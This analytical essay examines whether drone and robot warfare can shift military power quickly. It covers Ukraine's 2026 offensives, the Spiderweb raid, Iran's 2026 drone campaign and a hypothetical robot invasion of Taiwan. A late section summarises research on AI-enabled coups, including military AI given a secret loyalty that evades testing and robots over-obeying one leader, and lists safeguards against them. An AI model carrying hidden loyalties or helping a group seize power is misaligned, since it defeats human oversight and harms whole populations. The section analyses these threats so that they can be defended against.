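Ukraine's biggest gains of 2026 came further south. From 29 January its forces counterattacked around Oleksandrivka, mostly in the Dnipropetrovsk region, and the military claimed to have retaken 745 square kilometres and 26 settlements. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Aug. 10-13, 2026* (2026) reports that DeepState counted only 19 settlements. If the military's area figure is right, Ukraine regained almost 4 square kilometres a day there over six months, about twice Vivaldi's pace. In March Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached up to 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions,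 which ISW says would have been impossible in 2025.

#### Strikes on Russian supply routes

Ukraine greatly increased its mid-range strikes in spring 2026. New drones such as the Hornet, a cheap American-made aircraft with a range of 150 km, attacked trucks on the highways that supply the southern front and Crimea. By May, Russian sources were reporting attacks more than 160 km behind the front line. On 21 May, the Russian-installed head of the Kherson region restricted civilian trucks on the main road to Crimea.

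ISW found footage of strikes on at least 35 trucks and other vehicles in May. If each carried 10 tonnes, they carried 350 tonnes in total. An army of 700,000, roughly the size of Russia's force in Ukraine by public estimates, needs about 7,000 tonnes a day at 10 kg per soldier. The actual losses may be higher because many strikes leave no public footage, but the attacks probably did more damage by disrupting deliveries than by destroying cargo. Drivers who avoid a road, travel only at night or take long detours deliver less even if they lose no trucks. The Third Army Corps says its drones forced Russia to move fuel stores back across the border into the Voronezh region during Vivaldi.

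#### Explanations other than robots

ISW says there was no single reason for Ukraine's success. It points to several causes besides better drones:

- Ukraine moved to a system of army corps from early 2025, and made its DELTA data system mandatory for all units that August. Both improved planning.
- It attacked Russian air defences systematically from late 2025, with at least 107 strikes on launchers and radars by ISW's count. This opened the way for larger drones and crewed aircraft.
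- SpaceX blocked Russia's Starlink terminals in February. ISW (2026) reported that this was disrupting strikes by Rubikon, Russia's elite drone centre.
- Russia reportedly lost more soldiers each month than it recruited from December 2025 onwards.

SpaceX blocked the terminals three days after the Oleksandrivka attack began, so the block can't be the whole explanation, though it probably helped. The highway strikes intensified in May, too late to explain why Russia slowed between January and April, although Ukraine had been attacking roads closer to the front since late 2025. Better planning, the shortage of Russian soldiers and the loss of Rubikon's crews all began early enough to have contributed.

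Of the causes ISW gives, planning, recruitment and access to Starlink have little to do with how many robots an army owns. Several others depended on drones, which also inflicted most of the Russian casualties. Ground robots play almost no part in ISW's explanation, except perhaps by keeping the thin Ukrainian line supplied.

### How long the answers took

Each side has repeatedly countered the other's best ideas. The table gives approximate times, and those for fibre and interceptors are rough public estimates.

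| Problem | Answer | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small jammers spread along the front in 2023 | Russia flew fibre-optic drones from March 2024 | Up to a year |
| Russian fibre-optic drones | Ukraine made its own in quantity by early 2025 | Under a year |
| Russian long-range drones, from autumn 2022 | Ukraine used cheap interceptor drones in large numbers from mid-2025 | Nearly three years |
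| Ukrainian interceptors | Russia switched part of its production to faster jet-powered drones in 2026 | About a year |
| Rubikon's attacks on supply routes, from early 2025 | Ukraine hunted its drone crews from August 2025 at the latest | About six months, and as long again to take full effect |
| Russian drones steered through Starlink, in January 2026 | SpaceX blocked the terminals | Weeks |

A company can block a terminal, or a unit can change a radio frequency, in days or weeks. A new kind of unit takes about six months to make a difference, and a new machine usually takes about a year to reach the front in numbers. The two armies sometimes copy each other's ideas within a week, but a copy doesn't change the war until factories can produce enough of the equipment and schools can train enough people to use it. Interceptors took longest because they had to be cheap as well as effective,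 and because Ukraine could use guns and missiles in the meantime.

Crews from Russia's elite Rubikon centre worked out how to cut Ukrainian supply routes during the fighting in Russia's Kursk region in early 2025, and by the middle of the year the army had a method it could repeat elsewhere. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025) attributes Russia's faster advance that year partly to such a method, supported by new technology. The method helped Russia take Pokrovsk at the end of a 22-month campaign. Ukraine then killed many of Rubikon's operators, and by early 2026 the centre was much less effective. Rapid growth probably lowered its quality too, since Russia was trying to expand it faster than it could find skilled people. Meanwhile Ukraine was attacking Russian supply routes in much the same way, and at greater range a little over a year after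 Kursk.

Russia has also responded by attacking elsewhere. According to *Vivaldi erased Russia's Lyman pincer* (Thomas, 2026), Russian soldiers were infiltrating a strongpoint in front of Sloviansk from another direction in late September, after Vivaldi's early gains. Near Dobropillia, the one sector where ISW thought Russia still had the initiative at the start of November, Russian troops had made about 30 assaults a day since August. ISW also links Russia's heavy losses to its missile attacks on Ukrainian cities. More ground robots don't help much against ballistic missiles, and Bern describes the missile attacks as still intensifying in December.

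### Whether the change was gradual

Robots have changed tactics a great deal since 2022, but they have moved the front slowly, and each side's advantage has shrunk as the other adapted. In June, ISW called Ukraine's opportunity time-constrained and expected the fighting to become more mobile until Russian innovation caught up. It also said that neither army could yet turn a local success into a deep advance.

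Territory may be the wrong measure, however. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses in October at 54,400 killed or seriously wounded, the highest monthly figure of the war. Russia recruited about 940 contract soldiers a day in early 2026, or 29,000 a month, according to a Ukrainian government initiative. At that rate, October's losses exceeded recruitment by about 25,000. Even if the true losses were two-thirds of the Ukrainian figure, the gap would be about 7,000. An army can absorb such losses for a long time with little visible effect and then give way quickly. The Western Front barely moved for more than three years before the German army began its final retreat in 1918. In September 2022 Ukraine found a thinly held stretch of the Russian line and regained about 6,000 square kilometres in roughly two weeks, more than 20 times Vivaldi's total.

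If that happened again, the slow years would look like preparation for a sudden change, and drones would deserve much of the credit. Some evidence suggests that Ukraine's methods can be repeated. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine reruns its Vivaldi playbook outside Kramatorsk*, reports that ISW saw the same kind of months-long groundwork behind a later advance east of Sloviansk, where Ukrainian troops pushed Russian forces back across the Siverskyi Donets river.

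A Russian collapse would be harder to exploit now than in 2022. Ukrainian columns could drive through the gap then, but today they would have to bring fuel and ammunition across a kill zone, unless the Russian drone crews had also fled. An army in retreat may not be able to keep its drones flying, so a sudden change on the ground is still possible. It would follow years of attrition, though, rather than come from a state suddenly fielding a new force.

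The attacks were also small, and 28 remotely controlled robots are weak evidence of what 28,000 autonomous ones could do, especially against an enemy with few drones. Neither side has had such a large advantage in this war. Ukraine came closest in early 2026, when Russia lost its satellite links and many of its best drone crews within a few months. Ukraine used the opportunity well and regained hundreds of square kilometres, but it didn't break through.

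I think the gradual reading fits the evidence best so far, with one reservation about how fast advantages fade. Russia's better method worked for perhaps six months in 2025 before Ukraine began to make it less effective. Ukraine's advantage had lasted about ten months by the end of November 2026, and Russia had not found a full answer. The latest signs are mixed. In the week to 30 November, Jomini of the West recorded the smallest net Russian loss in six weeks, and Ukraine took no ground.

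## The test applied to three cases

A robotic force depends more on chargers, repair shops and replacements the longer it has to fight and the farther it is from home. A state that launches its whole stock of finished drones in one night needs almost none of these, while a robot army that lands on an island needs all of them within days. The five questions about building, supplying, controlling and repairing a force, and about its opponent, therefore have very different answers in different wars.

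### A surprise strike from a stored force

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases as far away as Siberia with 117 FPV drones, which it had hidden in prefabricated cabins and trucked near the runways. The operation, called Spiderweb, took 18 months to prepare, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Even in storage, the drones needed power, so the cabins had solar panels and batteries, and Ukrainian agents had to bribe Russian customs officers to let them in. Forces News reports that a fire and explosion destroyed one cabin on its lorry and killed the driver.

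Estimates of the damage vary fourfold. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* lists 41 aircraft destroyed, whereas Ukrainian officials quoted in Stars and Stripes said 12 were destroyed and 41 hit. American officials estimated about 10 destroyed and up to 20 hit, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Faces Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). Satellite images support the lower figures. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) used them to identify seven Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers as destroyed. Janes had counted 129 bombers of the three main types before the attack, so Russia lost about 8.5% of them. Ukraine used roughly eleven drones for each bomber destroyed.

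The exchange strongly favored Ukraine. The drones probably cost less than $100,000 in total, at a few hundred dollars each, though the 18 months of secret work must have cost far more. The Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 have been out of production for decades. Russia's air force received only two new bombers of the third type, the Tu-160, from its 2025 order of four. At two a year, replacing eleven aircraft would take more than five years.

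But Russia's air attacks on Ukraine increased over the rest of June, and the raid left Russia's nuclear deterrent almost intact. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia deploys about 1,796 strategic warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and only about 200 at bomber bases. If Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, 89% of the deployed warheads would have remained, most of them ready to launch within minutes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza (*Untangling Operation Spiderweb*, 2025) that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation.

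Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* takes a darker view, linking the raid to a coming crisis in strategic stability. It cites Ukraine's assessment that the damaged planes included some used for nuclear command and control. Losing such aircraft could make a nuclear power quicker to launch in a crisis. That would be very dangerous for everyone, including the attacker, but it is different from disarming the victim.

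A repeat would be harder. Russia now keeps most of its Tu-95s at one base in the Far East and has scattered the Tu-160s.

#### Iran's drones in 2026

Iran's attacks on American bases and Gulf states drew on a much larger stock. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders, but Iran kept fighting. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then 190 to 392 strikes a day for the next week.

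The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* estimates that Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 drones before a ceasefire on 7 April, 85–90% of them in the first two to three weeks. At the 1 March launch rate, 4,400 drones would have lasted five days. By early April, Iran was launching 20 to 50 a day. Bombing of its stores and factories explains part of the decline, so these figures don't show how long the stock would have lasted without the bombing.

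Defenders intercepted about 90% of the drones, so roughly 440 got through. Together with the missiles, they did a lot of damage:

- The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, found 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites by mid-April. Commanders moved most of their people away from some bases.
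- Peck (2026), in *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft*, reported a Pentagon watchdog's larger count in September.
- The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by 5 October from all causes, including accidents and friendly fire. Only 15 of them were clearly on the ground at bases. Another 45 were Reaper drones, and the list doesn't say where each was lost.

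Experts the Post consulted did not think the attacks had significantly limited the American bombing campaign. The economic damage was greater. According to the Washington Institute, Iran's drones and missiles paralysed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17%.

The defenders were also running short of interceptors. American forces used 53% of their THAAD interceptors and 43% of their Patriots, the two main missile-defence weapons, in the 40 days to 8 April, according to a CSIS estimate quoted in the Inquirer. At that rate the remaining THAAD interceptors would have lasted about five weeks.

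Neither side's opening attacks decided the war. *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026) describes Iranian attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain on 18 November, nearly nine months after the war began.

#### What a much larger first day could do

A richer state could launch far more drones than Iran did on its first day. A hundred times Iran's 1 March total would be about 87,000 drones. At $35,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion, which many governments could afford. Making them would take about 16 months at the rate Russia was launching such drones in late 2025. Defenders would run out of interceptors on the first night, so far more than 10% of the drones would get through. Nobody has seen an attack of that size, but it might wreck an air force, a power grid and a government within hours.

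Such an attack could defeat a small country without nuclear weapons if troops followed quickly. A nuclear power would still have its submarines at sea, which these drones cannot reach, and its missile silos, which they are too weak to break. Supply would hardly limit the attacker on the first day, but it would matter once the stockpile ran low, which took Iran two or three weeks. The attacker would then depend on its factories.

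### A year of robot-building, then a war across a sea

Suppose a country with far better AI than its rivals spends a year building ground robots, then lands them on an island like Taiwan, about 130 km from the mainland at the nearest point. It wants to make 100,000 supply trips a day there, 100 times as many as the example force.

A large car-making country with secure supplies of magnets and battery cells could build the robots. If converting car plants took eight months, production at a rate of 1.8 million a year would yield 600,000 robots in the remaining four months of the year. At 60% availability, the force needs about 167,000 robots to start with.

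The sea crossing is the hardest part. The daily load would be:

- 20,000 tonnes of cargo for the front
- 2,000 tonnes of diesel, spare parts and replacement robots
- 1,650 tonnes of food, water and other supplies for the 165,000 people who run the force, at 10 kg each.

That is nearly 24,000 tonnes, or 24 crossings a day by ships that carry 1,000 tonnes each and can unload over a beach. If the attacker has 100 such ships and loses a ship on 5% of crossings, it loses more than one a day, and ships take far longer to replace than robots. After about 63 days it has only 24 left, the minimum it needs if each ship crosses once a day. At a 10% loss rate it reaches that point in about 32 days.

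Power is a smaller problem. Charging the robots would take about 300 tonnes of diesel a day, less than a third of one shipload, and the generators would need a single delivery of at most nine shiploads. Control links would use the uplink capacity of about 11 satellites if people drove the robots remotely, or less than one if the robots had good driving software. No foreign company could switch off the network. Repair matters more, because without workshops on the island the force would have to ship in another 7,500 tonnes of replacement robots a day, which would take seven to eight more crossings.

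#### What the defender would do

The defender would attack the ships, and one-way machines suit that job because nobody has to supply them after launch. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, as wanting to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month, which he says "buys me the time for the rest of everything". Taiwan wants to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 uncrewed boats under a proposed budget that runs to 2033, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. If one boat in ten sank a ship, which is a guess, a thousand boats would be enough to sink the attacker's whole fleet. At one in thirty, they would sink a third of it.

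Earlier war games also favoured the defender. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes 24 games in which a Chinese invasion usually failed, though at a very high price in American and allied ships, aircraft and lives. The games were played before cheap drones dominated the war in Ukraine.

A year of robot-building would be hard to hide, but the warning would help a defender only if its own weapons arrived in time. Taiwan's purchases are spread over several years, and CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* describes a backlog of orders that includes coastal anti-ship systems and attack drones. Even 200,000 aerial drones would last only 22 days at the rate Ukraine uses them, which is shorter than the month in Paparo's plan. American ships would also have to travel far for repairs.

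#### Which assumptions change the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect | Do the ships still limit the force? |
|---|---|---|
| Factories double their capacity during the year | About 44% more robots than with constant capacity | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No operators; 60,000 people instead of 165,000; about one crossing fewer a day | Yes |
| Losses per crossing fall from 5% to 1% | The fleet lasts about 317 days instead of 63 | Probably not |
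| The attacker captures a working port | Two or three 10,000-tonne ships a day are enough | Not unless the port closes |
| Five years of building, with capacity doubling yearly | 32 times the capacity, which can include shipyards | Perhaps not, but rivals also get five years |

Doubling the number of factories adds little within a year because most of the extra capacity arrives late. Full autonomy would require far fewer operators but hardly any less tonnage.

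The attacker's loss rate at sea matters most. Far better AI might lower it by finding the defender's launch sites, boats and crews before they could attack. A forecaster who expects a quick victory across a strait should explain how the attacker would find launchers that the defender has scattered and hidden. American and Israeli forces controlled the air over much of Iran and still did not find enough Iranian launchers to stop the launches.

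Logistics would protect Taiwan much less against a blockade than against a landing, because the attacker would have no army ashore to feed, while the island's 23 million people would still need fuel and food by sea. Cheap uncrewed boats and drones suit a blockade well, and Iran's success in the Strait of Hormuz is a warning. CSIS's *Lights Out?* used 26 war games to study a Chinese blockade and concluded that it could cause serious hardship but would not be a low-risk option, because it could easily grow into a large war.

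Shipping would remain the limit on a landing until the attacker captured a port, destroyed most of the defender's launchers or built many more ships. Capturing a port or destroying the launchers might take weeks, but neither is certain. Building the ships would take years.

### Robots that seize their own country

A small group that uses robots to take over its own government avoids most of these problems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the oldest obstacle to a coup, which is that soldiers have to agree to take part. It describes four ways a group could get control of a military force:

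- Robots obey one leader because their designers gave that person's orders too much weight.
- An AI developer builds in a secret loyalty that the army's tests miss.
- Someone with far better hacking tools takes over the army's robots.
- A company or official builds a new force quickly and in secret.

In the first three, the state has already bought the robots, charged them and trained people to repair them. The plotters inherit a working supply system, so the question of whether they can build and sustain a force hardly arises.

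The force can also be small. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Three battalions are roughly 2,000 soldiers, and 2,000 humanoids would use about 20,000 kWh a day, roughly as much as 700 American homes. They could charge from the mains, would have to cross a few kilometres of city instead of a kill zone, and might be controlled over the mobile network.

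Repair would matter little at first. The example force's cargo robots break down after four days of work on average. If these robots broke down as often and nobody fixed them, nearly half would still be running after three days, and many coups succeed or fail faster than that. A robot that guards a doorway should also last longer than one that hauls 200 kg through mud.

Software and deployment are the main limits today. No army has thousands of robots that could occupy a ministry and control a crowd without human help. Forethought says its scenarios need AI far more capable than today's, and the first three also need an army that has widely deployed autonomous weapons. Both conditions could be met within years, and militaries that fear falling behind have a reason to rush.

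Secretly building a force would bring back some of the physical limits, because it takes factories, components and testing. But limits on output are weak protection against someone who needs only 2,000 humanoids, an eighth of the number made worldwide in 2025. Forethought also describes a company that already owns a huge workforce of robots and factories, and converts them to military use once the government tries to break the company up.

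Holding the country afterwards could take many more. A common rule of thumb for occupations is 20 police and soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or a million for a country of 50 million. A million humanoids would be more than 60 times the world's 2025 output and would need a large repair workforce. So a coup that met mass resistance could run into the same shortages as an invading army, probably within weeks. But people often give in once a takeover looks certain, and Forethought warns that strikes are less effective if AI can do the strikers' jobs. If humanoid output reaches millions a year around 2030, the shortage of humanoids will also ease.

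Supply problems would do little to protect a country here, so the protection has to come from design. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, that armies use AI from several independent companies, and that systems refuse illegal orders. Governments could add a physical safeguard by putting chargers, ammunition and maintenance under separate commanders. This would work only if each commander could cut off the robots within hours and the robots could not take what they needed.

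### A checklist for the next claim

Anyone who predicts that robots will cause a sudden shift in power should be able to supply the figures in the first column. The second column gives comparison values, mostly from Ukraine.

| Figure to ask for | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Machines in store today, and deliveries per day | Ukraine used about 9,000 drones a day in 2026 |
| Losses per trip, and the number of trips behind the estimate | About 5% in ordinary sectors; 25–33% around Kupiansk |
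| Launches per success | About 10 long-range drones for each one that reached a target; 11 FPV drones per bomber destroyed in June 2025 |
| Tonnes per day, and the vehicles for every stage of the journey | 200 tonnes take 20 large trucks and then 1,000 ground robots |
| Generators and battery packs | 25–50 generators and 500–1,000 packs per 1,000 trips |
| People per robot, including mechanics | About one; perhaps 0.4 with very good driving software |
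| Share of the work that needs a control link, and under what conditions | 7% of one prepared 20 km route |
| Suppliers of magnets and battery cells | China makes about 90% of the magnets |
| Time to convert or build factories | 6–10 months to convert a car plant; two years or more for a new Western robot factory |

Some signs suggest that the forecaster has skipped a step:

- The forecast begins on the day the software is ready and allows no time for crews, chargers or ships.
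- It gives the size of the fleet but says nothing about daily losses, or about how long the war would last.
- The only damage figures come from the attacker.
- A demonstration on a prepared route stands in for thousands of trips under fire.
- It treats a fall in enemy launches as proof that the weapons are gone. Ten days into the Iran war, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited an 83% drop in drone launches as a sign of success. An essay in War on the Rocks pointed out that this measured what Iran was doing and not what it could still do.
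- The rival spends the whole build-up doing nothing.
- The forecast ends when the conventional battle is won, with no mention of the loser's nuclear submarines.
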